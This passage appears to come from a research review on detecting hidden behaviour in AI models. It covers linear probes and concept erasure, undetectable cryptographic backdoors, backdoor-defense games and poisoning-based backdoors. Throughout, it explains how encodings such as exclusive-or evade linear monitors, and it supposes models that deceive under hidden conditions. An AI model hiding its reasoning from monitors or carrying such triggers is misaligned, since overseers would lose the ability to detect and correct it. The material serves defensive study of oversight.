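*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used to fit logistic regression.

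With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If all the classes share the same average activation, the predictor gives the same output at each class's average, so it can do no better than a constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to lower its loss.

Least-squares concept erasure enforces this condition by removing the part of each activation that correlates with the label, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a label with two values, the method removes at most one direction, after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Everything else stays, including any information about the label that lies in combinations of coordinates.

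The exclusive-or is the simplest such combination. It is the earlier example of a label that depends on the product of two numbers, rewritten with 0 and 1. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two points with label 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), average (½, ½), and so do the two points with label 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Logistic regression therefore gives every point a probability of 50%, but a nonlinear probe can learn the formula a + b − 2ab, which equals the label.

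A linear score can still be useful when the two groups have equal averages, because accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses. In this example, the rule "a + b is above ½" gets three of the four points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC. If four bad cases score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction and every harmless case scores 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75 and a threshold of ½ catches three of the four bad cases with no false alarms. Ordinary fitting would not find this probe if the averages were also equal in every other direction, because a constant prediction would already minimise its loss.

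A developer can try nonlinear probes, but the number of combinations to search grows quickly. If the label were the exclusive-or of three unknown coordinates out of 4,096, any two of them would reveal nothing about the label, and there would be about 11 billion sets of three to search. Shortcuts exist for codes this simple, but cryptography depends on codes for which nobody knows a shortcut. Several theorems use cryptography to show that hidden behaviour can be impossible for any practical inspection to detect.

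### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows its secret change what a model does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. An efficient test is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some deeper networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power.

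| Result | Models covered | What the inspector sees | Inspector's computing power | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, limited access | Any classifier | Outputs for inputs of the inspector's choice | Polynomial time | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Two simple types: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Polynomial time | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
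| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the other layers | All weights | Unlimited | None |

The first result covers every classifier but gives the inspector much less access than a language model's developer has. The other two give the inspector full access but don't cover today's language models, which learn their first layer and don't meet the limits on later layers.

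The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the backdoor is a secret that lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues show that such pairs of inputs also exist for honestly trained networks of this type, and that nobody can find them efficiently without the secret, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoored and honest networks are almost indistinguishable because the difference is in what the trainer knows. A model that deceives under some condition, however, has to compute that condition itself, which gives a monitor something to detect.

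Goldwasser and colleagues also consider making a backdoor harmless without detecting it. A defender can run the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers so that the noise masks a small hidden change. This defense requires a limit on how much the attacker may alter an input, and an attacker who knows the type of noise can prepare for it.

### Checking one input at a time

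Monitors have an easier task than these inspectors, because they judge a particular input while the model processes it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function f from some class. The attacker then receives a randomly chosen trigger input x\* and produces a second function f\* that differs from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, can examine the function's complete description, and must decide which pair it received.

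With unlimited computing power, the defender's highest guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign labels in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender loses about 0.1% of the time, multiplied by that constant. To win, the defender repeatedly learns a fresh function from small samples of the given function's behaviour and lets the fresh functions vote on the suspicious input. Small samples seldom include an altered point, so the vote usually recovers the original answer.

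This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender limited to polynomial time can still win for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include the computations of neural networks, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance against the worst-case attacker. This second result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and of efficient obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it started as.

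A defender with unlimited computing power would win this game, so the circuit's description and the input contain the information needed, as the data-processing inequality suggests. The efficient defender can run the circuit and see its answer, but recognising that the answer is abnormal is hard.

For some classes, reading the mechanism works better than learning from examples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at the end of a path, called a leaf. Any input that follows the same paths as the trigger in both the original and altered trees gets the altered answer, so at least one of those paths must be long for the change to affect few inputs. Long paths are rare in normal use. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 questions deep. The defender only has to check the path's length and needs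 no labelled examples.

This defence resembles an activation monitor that looks for unusual internal states, but it does not extend easily to other models. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that has a single trigger. Every component of the formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so checking the components one by one for rare combinations would miss the trigger.

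### What the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 change

Most of these impossibility results rest on unproved assumptions, and AI systems have begun to find new results in cryptography. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company found no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. The backdoor papers' lattice assumptions also concern unstructured lattices, so they look slightly safer than before.

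The review group also refers to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a basic logic problem must take to solve. This does not overturn the theorems either, because they only require a running time longer than any polynomial, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still take that long.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards were not among them. Goldwasser and colleagues' first result needs only one secure signature scheme, so it would still hold if others were broken. Outside researchers cannot yet check whether the weaknesses affect the assumptions behind known obfuscators. If they did, a proof that the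 defenders' task is impossible in the worst case would no longer apply, but this would not give defenders a working monitor.

### Whether training would hide information this well

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason to agree. They argue that small changes can destroy a cryptographic system's security, and that models that learn from noisy data cannot easily express the operations involved. Gradient descent also works by small improvements, and a partly formed cipher may hide nothing, in which case training would not develop it further.

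Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns part of this intuition into a theorem. Suppose that a hidden rule decides when a model misbehaves, and that the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure to get a model that recognises the rule, so an attacker could not use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

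Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. When the secret rule was easy, the success rates of the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was built on a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

The theorem also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them. This is a serious gap for monitors under training pressure, because a model might come to misbehave under a condition that nobody wrote down, leaving the developer without labelled cases. The decoder guaranteed by the theorem is also as large as the model, whereas most monitors use a linear probe, which Kaneko calls a suboptimal choice for the defender.

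Training could also defeat a practical monitor without reaching a cryptographic worst case. Developers often refit probes on a thousand or so labelled replies, and an encoding that took a hundred times as many examples to learn would evade them. Fel and colleagues found that a small network rebuilt a feature in nonlinear form after frequent removal, so training can move at least one step in that direction. In language models, though, refitted linear probes have usually recovered detection, and evasion has sometimes reduced a model's performance on hard tasks. Bogdanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution, because the random projections in their networks are a standard machine learning tool and contain cryptographic hardness that nobody designed into them. However, that hardness applies to finding unusual inputs, not to reading a state that the network itself uses.

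Developers have a record of how their model was trained, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone with the secret key used to build their circuit could easily detect its hidden trigger. A model's training data and saved earlier versions might help in a similar way, though nobody has proved that they would be enough. Christiano and colleagues are less hopeful about defences that learn a new model from examples, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They would prefer defences that examine the model's mechanism, as the decision-tree check does.

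The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* offers a conjecture that would support this approach. The conjecture is that, in a restricted setting, any property of a computation that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence has a reason that can be written down and checked. It has not been proved, and even if it is true, a reason that is easy to check could be very hard to find.
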